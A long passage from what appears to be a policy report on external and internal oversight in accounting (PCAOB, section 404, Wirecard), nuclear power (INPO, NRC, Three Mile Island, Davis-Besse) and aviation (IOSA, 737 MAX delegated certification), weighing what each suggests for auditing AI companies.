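The PCAOB's effect is hard to measure because its inspections began alongside the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley and covered every American firm that audits listed companies. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found a comparison group among foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors are also subject to PCAOB inspection, but some governments refused to let the inspectors in.

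Auditors open to inspection were more likely than other auditors to warn that a client might go out of business and to report material weaknesses. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began, so the countries that admitted inspectors are unlikely to have had better auditors to begin with. Lamoreaux reports that the differences appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

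DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed American audit firms over time. When inspectors reported more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls and charged higher fees. The adverse opinions went to clients whose controls were in fact weak, which suggests that the auditors weren't issuing more warnings merely to protect themselves.

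DeFond and Lennox explain that the result could have been different, because inspectors might pick unrepresentative audits, and an auditor that charges more and criticises more is more likely to lose the client. The study controls for fixed differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year, but it cannot fully rule out that firms with bad reports were already improving for other reasons.

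In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett studied how investors responded to earnings news before and after inspections of auditors began. Inspections started at different times for different companies, depending on their audit firm and when their financial year ended. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This study and Lamoreaux's offer the best support for the view that inspections caused the changes observed, because government decisions and calendar dates largely determined which auditors faced inspection and when. Neither study shows directly how much fraud or error inspections prevented.

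The improvement apparently did not come from clients punishing bad auditors. A study by Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman of 483 inspection reports from a two-year period found that firms with negative reports did not lose market share, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. This may be partly because the public sees only part of each report. Criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls stay confidential if the firm deals with them within 12 months. In September 2026, the PCAOB published further portions of two old reports because the firms had not dealt with the criticisms in time. The prospect of confidentiality gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it also means clients have less information for comparing auditors.

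Audit firms also inspect their own audits, so they too are checked from both inside and outside. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that staff can often predict which of their audits the firm will inspect, and put extra work into those. After a good rating, their effort falls back to its old level, much as hospital deaths rose again once the inspectors had left. After a bad rating, they work harder on that client's later audits. This improves the client's accounts, but only at firms whose internal inspection programme the PCAOB has not judged deficient. This is some of the most direct evidence that internal checks work better when they are good enough to satisfy an outside inspector.

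Evidence on companies' own internal auditors is weaker. Matthew Ege's 2015 study in *The Accounting Review* rated internal audit teams on competence and objectivity. Managers were less likely to commit misconduct at companies with better teams, even after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. Companies caught in misconduct improved their teams afterwards. However, honest managers may be more willing to pay for good internal auditors, so this association doesn't establish that the auditors prevented misconduct.

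### What section 404 costs

The SEC expected the managers' part of section 404 to cost an average of $91,000 per company per year. But 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion, surveyed by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, reported that the full cost of the first year averaged $4.36 million. Auditors had been testing large numbers of minor controls, and in 2007 the PCAOB replaced its standard with one that directed them to the riskiest controls. An SEC survey later found that the average annual cost had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

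The burden falls most heavily on small companies. Peter Iliev's 2010 study in the *Journal of Finance* compared American companies just above and just below $75 million of publicly held shares, because those below could delay complying with section 404. Iliev found that section 404 made reported earnings more cautious but reduced the market value of small companies overall. The two groups were otherwise similar, so this is good evidence that section 404 caused these effects. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, found in 2025 that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from the outside test.

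Exemption also has costs. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that about 9% of exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective. Between 2007 and 2014, exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees, but uncorrected weaknesses in their controls reduced their earnings by about $719 million. These estimates depend on a statistical model of which companies had hidden weaknesses, so the exact balance between savings and losses is uncertain, but they suggest that managers' assessments are less reliable when no outsider tests them.

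### Wirecard and the limits of an audit

European governments also tightened the supervision of auditors after Enron. Wirecard, a payments company that joined Germany's main share index in 2018, nevertheless received clean audit opinions from EY for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion that the company claimed to have in Philippine banks could not be found. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

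Asking a bank how much money a client holds there is one of the most basic audit checks. According to the *Financial Times*, EY did not get this confirmation directly from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep large sums for three years, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. The newspaper's reporters had been raising doubts about the company since 2015. Germany's financial regulator responded to their reporting in 2019 by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

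Wirecard paid its own auditor, EY, as companies almost everywhere do. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, but the audited company still pays. Wirecard had even less protection than an American company, since its supervisory board had no audit committee until 2019. Researchers have tested other ways of paying auditors, most notably in pollution control.

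The case also exposed what accountants call the expectations gap, the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors promise. Many people take a clean opinion to mean that the money exists and nobody is stealing it. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. After Wirecard collapsed, EY pointed out that even a thorough audit may not uncover a fraud in which several people conspire and forge documents. But EY had also failed to do some of what auditors already promise. Germany's audit regulator found that the firm had breached its professional duties, and in 2023 it fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

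The public certainly expects too much of auditors. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers for its 2024 report. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal auditors 14% and outside auditors 3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to outside auditors, because most of the cases involved theft or bribery, which they do not mainly look for.

Andersen's collapse let economists estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed old frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the increase in exposed frauds to estimate that only about a third are normally detected. In the earlier formula for repeated audits, that would put d, the share of faults found, at about 0.33, even with journalists, regulators and employees helping the auditors. The estimate relies on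 events around 2002, and detection may have improved since.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The best-known measure of audit quality is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest American firms, the first four of which are known as the Big Four:

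| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates don't describe a firm's work as a whole. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at these firms in 2025 led the client to correct its accounts. However, the Center represents the audit profession, and its count leaves out any errors that nobody found.

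Two decades of inspections have not brought steady improvement. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports a different pattern in an international survey by audit regulators, where findings are less common than in 2014 but have risen since 2022.

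Firms inspected more often do not consistently do better either. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) covers American firms outside the large networks. In 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in 52% of the audits they examined at firms they visit every year, and in 53% at firms they visit about every three years. In 2025 the rates were 18% and 32%. The two groups also differ in firm size, so even the 2025 gap may have little to do with how often inspectors visit.

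The sharp fall in 2025 could mean that audits got better or that inspectors became more lenient. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is sceptical. The essay calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. It also notes that the PCAOB dated the latest four reports up to nine weeks apart, but dated the previous year's reports on the same day. One possible reason is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, though the essay says this is speculation about a confidential process.

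Some evidence counts against this suspicion. The PCAOB's acting chair announced in September 2025 that rates were falling, months before most of the current board took office. The rate at foreign members of the large networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, so inspectors were not more lenient everywhere. But outsiders cannot see the draft findings, so they can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

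The suspicion arises because the PCAOB has lost much of its political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) puts the cut at 9%. Enforcement had already slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year.

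In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' interests, Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It has also proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The PCAOB explains that the new quality-control standard may impose unnecessary costs.

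The PCAOB is still operating, however. In November it approved a five-year strategy and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts to examine. This could let them inspect more audits with the same staff, but they might also miss problems that the firms missed.

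### What does not carry over to AI

Brundage and colleagues want a PCAOB-style body to oversee AI auditors, but those auditors would have far fewer agreed measures than accountants do. Accountants have had centuries to settle how to record cash, debts and sales, and two competent auditors who count the same money should get the same total. AI has no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, and competent teams testing the same model can reach different answers because they chose different prompts.

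Financial auditors can also check a company's records against those kept by its banks and customers. EY could have exposed the fraud at Wirecard sooner by asking its banks directly how much money it had. An AI company's test results and release decisions are mostly recorded only inside the company, although a cloud provider might be able to confirm how much computing power it used.

A company's accounting controls change slowly, so an annual audit opinion usually stays useful until the next one. But Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an AI audit's conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

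The accounting model may suit some parts of an AI company better than others. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes, including the one for company accounts. They recommend leaving audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight, much as in accounting, but want public bodies to be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of models, where the risks are uncertain and the information is sensitive. They did not measure how well any of the regimes worked, so their recommendation rests on how closely AI's risks resemble those of other industries.

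## Nuclear power: confidential peer review alongside a public regulator

Two outside bodies inspect American nuclear plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the power companies fund and govern, sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other power companies, grades the plant, and INPO keeps the results confidential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, inspects the same plants, but it publishes its assessments and can order a plant to shut down.

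### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made a similar mistake but recovered in time, and nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

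The power companies founded INPO before the end of the year. Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all the others. The companies also had money at stake, because the Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that plant's insurance. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power and a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this shared liability led the companies to police one another.

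After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its teams review American plants about every six years, in place of an INPO visit.

### From plant visits to shared standards

Every plant must run its own programme for recording and analysing abnormal events. Before visiting a plant, an INPO team of 15 to 20 people studies its data. On site, the team watches the staff at work and tests the operators on a simulator. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the team judges what it sees against "performance objectives", broad statements of good practice that INPO and the industry write together and that often exceed legal requirements.

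The team's report lists strengths and "areas for improvement". The plant must respond with specific repairs, and the next team checks whether they worked. At a private closing meeting, the chief executive also hears the plant's grade, from 1 (excellent) to 5, and any impressions too subjective for the written report. Rees describes annual gatherings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's grades, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the peers whose business it endangered.

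INPO also lets the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, read the reports. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to its board and ultimately suspend its membership, which would make insurance hard to get. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

The companies INPO reviews pay its costs, and their chief executives sit on its board, so it appears to have a serious conflict of interest. But unlike a company choosing its accountants, a plant cannot switch to a more lenient reviewer, and INPO's other members have good reason to want strict reviews.

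Repeated visits let INPO notice when several plants share a weakness. In 2005, it compared its visits to boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American designs, and found that some plants were not properly following the industry's guidance on cracks inside the reactor vessel. INPO reported this to the industry committee responsible for the guidance and wrote to all the companies. Its teams found considerable improvement the following year. Visiting staff also take ideas home, and the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006 alone.

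INPO has raised its standards over the years, and the number of plants with the top two grades has stayed roughly constant, so the grades can show which plants lag behind but not whether the industry has become safer. Plants also took decades to adopt common measurements. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that all the plants in his region, which includes several foreign countries, had begun reporting the same data only about three years earlier.

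### The regulator's part

The NRC checks whether plants obey the law and keeps inspectors permanently on site. It put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its highest category for 2025 (Nuclear News, *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, 2026). INPO evaluates how well a company runs its plants, including how well headquarters supports them. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

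The two bodies share some work. The NRC relies on an INPO-supported board to accredit training programmes, and its staff can read INPO's reports at the plants. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a plant to report, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it. But under a policy the NRC described in 1994, its inspectors normally neither cite nor follow up an INPO finding unless the finding involves a significant safety issue.

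### Peach Bottom, 1987

Managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted INPO's criticism. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that the president of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO had found declining performance in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5, and the managers were so defensive at the closing meeting that Pate wrote to the chief executive about it. The NRC criticised the managers too. In autumn 1986, INPO improved the grade to 4.

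Over the following months, operators slept on duty. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the shifts more professional, complained to managers without success and then told the NRC. The NRC received the information on March 24, 1987, and ordered the plant to shut down a week later (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). Witnesses in the company's own investigation described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

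INPO had correctly identified bad management, but the management had not improved after more than two years of warnings. INPO's visitors had also been less likely than the engineers to see the worst behaviour, because operators have a strong reason to stay awake while a team is grading them.

The shutdown did not immediately change the managers' attitude. When INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5 in September 1987, the chief executive asked why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's board. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", blamed senior managers for it, and asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned within weeks, and the chief executive took early retirement. The NRC let the plant restart in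 1989.

Pate had made many of the same criticisms in 1985, when the plant was still running and earning money. The company probably took them more seriously once it needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

Pate also objected to some of the company's planned remedies, which included quality inspectors on every shift, a larger review board, outside experts and further groups to check whether the other checks worked. Pate accepted that some were necessary but thought that so many would weaken the responsibility of the managers who ran the plant. A company that adds internal and external auditors could weaken its own managers' responsibility in the same way.

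### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If it had failed and the backup systems had not worked, the core would probably have melted.

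GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC had consistently rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer and had therefore inspected it less. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. In under three of those years, staff cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. NRC inspectors knew about the leakage and the rust but did not realise what they meant. In late 2001, after similar cracks were found at another plant, the NRC drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of December. It then compromised with FirstEnergy on a mid-February shutdown.

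INPO's view of the plant is harder to establish because its grades are private. INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, its lowest grade, for over a decade, so it cannot have given Davis-Besse a 5 while the lid was corroding. An INPO review from January 1993 did become public. It contained five findings, on matters such as teamwork and the measurement of workers' radiation doses. The NRC (1994) told a senator who had asked about the report that INPO's summary included none of these findings and mentioned only strengths.

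The plant's internal checks had failed as well. Engineers had left boric acid on the lid after each refuelling since at least 1996. A modification would have made the lid easier to inspect, but the company had postponed it at least 11 times. In 2000, staff found red-brown deposits on the reactor lid. In May 2001, a Davis-Besse engineer told an industry workshop about an earlier leak at the plant, in which staff had not recognised that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion.

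According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the industry and the NRC had both considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that staff would notice a leak long before it did serious damage. The NRC had not independently verified some of the industry's assumptions, and few of its staff knew of tests in which leaking acid had corroded steel at up to four inches a year. The plant, the industry and the regulator were separate organisations, but their checks all failed in the same way because they shared a mistaken belief.

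After the incident, INPO told every plant to study the case and assess its own attitude to safety. In 2003 it began visits to look specifically for this kind of leak and corrosion. The industry published eight principles of "safety culture" in 2004, and the following year INPO added them to the objectives its teams use at every plant. Some of the knowledge behind these changes had existed for years, but the industry acted on it only after a near-disaster.

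### How much credit INPO deserves

According to INPO, the typical American plant in the early 1980s had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power. By 2007, most plants had none in a year, and the median plant produced over 91%. Workers' total radiation dose and their accident rate had both fallen by a factor of seven. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the early improvement, arguing that it created a shared sense of professional duty among managers, but also thinks it needed the threat of the NRC behind it.

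INPO's effect is hard to test because every American company with a nuclear plant joined, which leaves no comparison group. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures. Dozens of new reactors opened in the 1980s, and new reactors tend to shut down more often until operators fix the early faults. Some weak plants closed in the 1990s, which improved the average. Companies also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since even a simple one costs about $10 million by Place's estimate. Camacho cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns, but a model cannot replace a comparison group.

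Changes of ownership may also explain some of the improvement. From 1999, utilities whose prices the state regulated sold many of their reactors to independent power producers, which had more to gain from keeping them running. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with reactors that were not. After the sales, safety did not get worse and improved on some measures, while output rose. INPO reviewed both groups, so its visits are unlikely to explain the difference. However, most of the fall in emergency shutdowns came before the sales began, so INPO, the NRC and growing experience are more likely causes of the early gains.

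Shutdowns are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a disaster, and meltdowns are too rare for that risk to be measured directly. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. The chance of that would be about 41% (e^−0.9) if the true rate were one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years, and about 91% if it were one per 50,000. The record fits both rates reasonably well, although the plants would be ten times safer at the second.

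### What secrecy buys and what it hides

The main argument for INPO's secrecy is that people admit more when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Public Citizen, a consumer group, went to court to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. INPO objected that publication would make plant staff less candid, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports. Secrecy also makes it easier for companies to let in one another's staff. Nuclear companies had less to lose by doing so in 1979, when most of them had local monopolies, than AI developers would, since they compete for the same customers.

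Pate's letter on Peach Bottom partly supports this argument, since few companies would welcome a reviewer that might publish such criticism. Yet the NRC had already complained of the managers' "defensive attitude" in its own 1986 assessment, so harsh criticism did not depend on secrecy. The plant's neighbours had no way of knowing that INPO had given it the lowest possible grade. Pate even had to ask for copies to go to the co-owners, although they too were INPO members.

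Leaks have also exposed problems that secrecy had hidden. In 1993 Public Citizen compared INPO's reports on 56 plants with the NRC's public assessments and found many discrepancies. The NRC replied that the two bodies largely agreed about Davis-Besse, and that their reports differed because they had different purposes. But while investigating the complaint, the NRC found that a supervisor who should have read INPO's report on the plant had not, and that this had also happened elsewhere. In 2002, INPO warned the companies confidentially that the root cause at Davis-Besse, putting production ahead of safety, might be a wider problem. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), the public found out because somebody gave the report to the *New York Times*, and INPO's spokesman would not discuss the details.

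Similar arguments arise over how much of an AI audit report a company may redact. In nuclear power, the public has at least had the NRC's own inspections and published ratings. The NRC now plans fewer inspections, which Nieh has justified partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. People outside the industry would then have to put more trust in peer reviews they cannot read.

INPO's reach is also uncertain, because membership is voluntary and many of the companies designing new reactors have never run one. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. One company, Oklo, hoped to join within the year, while an adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. Insurers may eventually push these companies to join, since insurers refer to INPO's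 practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

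## Aviation: airline self-monitoring, shared audits and Boeing's delegated certification

An airline monitors its own flights, outside auditors check it under an industry scheme, and its national regulator licenses it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits the regulators. Aircraft makers work under different rules. In the United States, some Boeing employees can certify aircraft on the government's behalf, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two 737 MAX crashes.

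### How airlines check their own flights

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning.

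The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. The space agency NASA runs it, because pilots might not confess mistakes to the body that can take away their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Many airlines have similar schemes. Reports can explain why a mistake happened, but because they are voluntary, they are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen.

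Flight-data monitoring helps fill that gap. Software reads the recordings from ordinary flights and flags events such as a landing approach that was too fast or too steep. One fast approach may be due to gusty wind, but fifty at the same airport suggest a bad procedure. ICAO has required this monitoring on larger airliners since 2005.

Some airlines also put trained observers in the cockpit on normal flights. The observers record errors and how the crew dealt with them, but not the pilots' names. Continental Airlines did this in 1996, changed its training, and repeated the exercise in 2000. Approaches outside the airline's limits fell by 70%, according to ICAO's 2002 manual on the method. This result comes from one airline, with no comparison group, and pilots may fly more carefully with an observer behind them.

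A safety management system brings this information together. The airline must identify hazards, decide what to do about them and check whether the remedy worked. Internal auditors then examine whether the system itself works, for example by tracing a sample of pilots' reports to see if anyone acted on them.

### One audit in place of many

Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights, and starting in 2000, US airlines had to review the safety of their foreign partners before the government would approve such deals. Ten airlines that are all partners would need 90 audits if each audited the other nine, but only ten if they all accepted one shared audit of each airline.

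The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, launched a shared audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), in 2003. A full audit covers roughly 900 requirements in areas such as pilot training, maintenance and cargo, and airlines normally repeat it every two years. IATA accredits the audit firms, and for most of the scheme's history the airline has chosen and paid one of them. An airline must correct every breach of a mandatory standard to join or stay on the public registry. The full report is confidential, but a partner airline can read it with the audited airline's permission. The public can see from the registry which airlines passed, which is more than it learns from the nuclear industry's peer reviews.

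IOSA also connects internal and external audits. Since 2015, airlines renewing their registration have had to audit themselves against the IOSA standards between visits and give the results to the outside auditors, who check how reliable the self-audits are. More recently, IATA has moved to audits that focus on each airline's particular risks. This uses auditors' time better but makes airlines' results harder to compare.

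IATA regularly revises the standards manual in response to new ICAO rules, auditors' findings and accidents. A new requirement may start as a recommended practice, which an airline can fail without losing its registration, and become mandatory later. This happened with the requirements for safety management systems.

Learning from accidents depends on governments publishing what they find. IATA (2026) calculates that investigators had completed reports on only 63% of the accidents that happened between 2019 and 2023. In Africa, the region with the highest accident rate, the figure was 19%. IATA has set up a central collection of recommendations from finished reports, but it cannot help with accidents that have no finished report.

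### Auditing the regulators

ICAO began auditing national regulators in the 1990s as a voluntary and confidential service. It made the audits compulsory in 1999 and now publishes each country's scores. Its auditors examine whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a sound process for licensing airlines, but they do not audit the airlines themselves.

ICAO cannot ground a country's airlines, so its findings matter mainly because other governments act on them. In 2015 it issued a public warning about how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The threat of losing routes gave the Thai government a strong reason to fix the problems, which an unpublished report might not have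 given it.

### Are audited airlines safer?

Airlines on the IOSA registry have much lower accident rates than other airlines. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives these figures:

| | On the IOSA registry | Not on the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 2025 | 30 | 21 |
| Accidents per million flights, 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |
| Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 | 0.92 | 2.40 |

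Only eight of the 51 accidents in 2025 were fatal, because IATA also counts accidents that seriously damage an aircraft. Airlines outside the registry made about a fifth of all flights but had 21 of the accidents. If accident rates had been equal, they would have had about 11, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

IATA treats the difference as evidence that standardised audits are valuable. But IATA runs the scheme, and the two groups of airlines differ in other ways. IATA requires its member airlines to be on the registry if they are eligible, and about 344 of the 450 registered airlines are members. Many are large, established companies that could afford newer aircraft and better training before IOSA existed. An airline that expects to fail the audit also has little reason to apply.

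Another difference, according to IATA, is that airlines outside the registry mainly fly small turboprops. Turboprops had 15 accidents in 2025, or 4.08 per million flights, compared with 1.03 per million for jets. But IATA's figures limit how much this can explain. They imply that turboprops made about 3.7 million flights worldwide, while airlines outside the registry made about 8.2 million, so most of those airlines' flights must have been on jets.

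IATA also publishes separate figures for jets, which show that its members had 0.70 accidents per million flights. Subtracting the members' figures from the world total leaves a rate of between 2 and 3 for non-members' jets. Members did better than non-members in six of the eight regions, so neither aircraft type nor broad region explains the whole gap. But countries within a region can have very different regulators, and a well-supervised airline may be both safer and more likely to pass an audit.

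The comparison also depends on the measure. IATA calculates a "fatality risk" by weighting each accident by the share of people on board who died. In 2024 this was zero for airlines outside the registry, so the registered airlines had the worse record. In 2025 it rose to 0.45 per million flights for unregistered airlines, against 0.17 for all airlines. A few crashes can reverse the ranking, and some have little to do with what IOSA covers. IATA found that airport facilities, such as rigid obstacles near runways, contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025.

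Independent research gives little reason to credit IOSA with the general improvement in safety. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight had roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. Safety was therefore already improving more than thirty years before IOSA began, as engines, navigation and training got better.

A more convincing test would follow airlines before and after they joined and compare them with similar airlines that joined later. But an airline with 200,000 flights a year and one accident per million flights would average about one accident every five years, so researchers would need many airlines and many years to detect even a large effect. They could use flight-data warnings instead, if airlines were willing to share them. So far, IOSA has clearly reduced duplicate audits and given airlines a common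 set of standards. It may well have prevented accidents too, but the gap in accident rates doesn't measure how many.

### Internal audit, self-certification and external audit

Suppose a mechanic at a Boeing factory opens a panel on a new 737 to make a repair and then closes it. An internal auditor might check whether the factory reliably records such jobs and report any weakness to the board. The auditor would not decide whether that aircraft could fly.

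Somebody must make that decision by issuing an airworthiness certificate. It is self-certification if a Boeing employee issues the certificate, even though the employee uses the FAA's authority. It is an external audit if an FAA inspector examines the factory or checks how Boeing's employees decide which aircraft to certify. An AI company also self-certifies when its safety team approves a model for release.

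Congress first allowed the FAA to delegate such work in the 1920s, and Boeing received its current form of authorisation in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an outside expert panel, reports that Boeing's delegated unit has over 1,000 people. Some approve designs and witness tests, and others inspect aircraft. While they do this work, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently of it, although Boeing pays their salaries.

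Delegation gives the FAA access to more engineers than it could employ, and these engineers know the aircraft well. Despite this delegation, Stein and colleagues classify aircraft certification as a regime in which public bodies are heavily involved, from developing the audit to judging the evidence. For the 737 MAX, however, the FAA left much of this work to Boeing.

### The 737 MAX crashes

The MAX, a new version of the 737, had larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor, even a faulty one, and made the software more powerful during development. The FAA had delegated much of the certification, including work on this software, to Boeing's unit, and key FAA staff did not fully understand how the system had changed.

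A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, after faulty readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA took back the job of issuing a certificate for each new MAX.

Investigators for the House of Representatives obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated employees. Of those who replied, 39% had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020 the FAA proposed a $1.25 million fine over other incidents. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reports the FAA's allegations that managers had harassed delegated staff to speed up inspections and threatened to replace them. The FAA also alleged that Boeing had refused to interview a manager for a promotion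 because that manager had reported undue pressure.

Boeing's delegated certification is formally called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). In 2021, the government's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

The failure had other causes besides delegation. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. An outside reviewer who depended on Boeing for information could therefore have been misled too, even if no Boeing employee had approved anything.

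### What the 2020 law changed

Congress kept delegation but tried to make the employees harder to influence. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 gave the FAA a say in who joins a company's delegated unit and introduced penalties for interfering with the unit's members. It also required aircraft makers to adopt safety management systems, which had been compulsory for US airlines since 2015 but voluntary for manufacturers.

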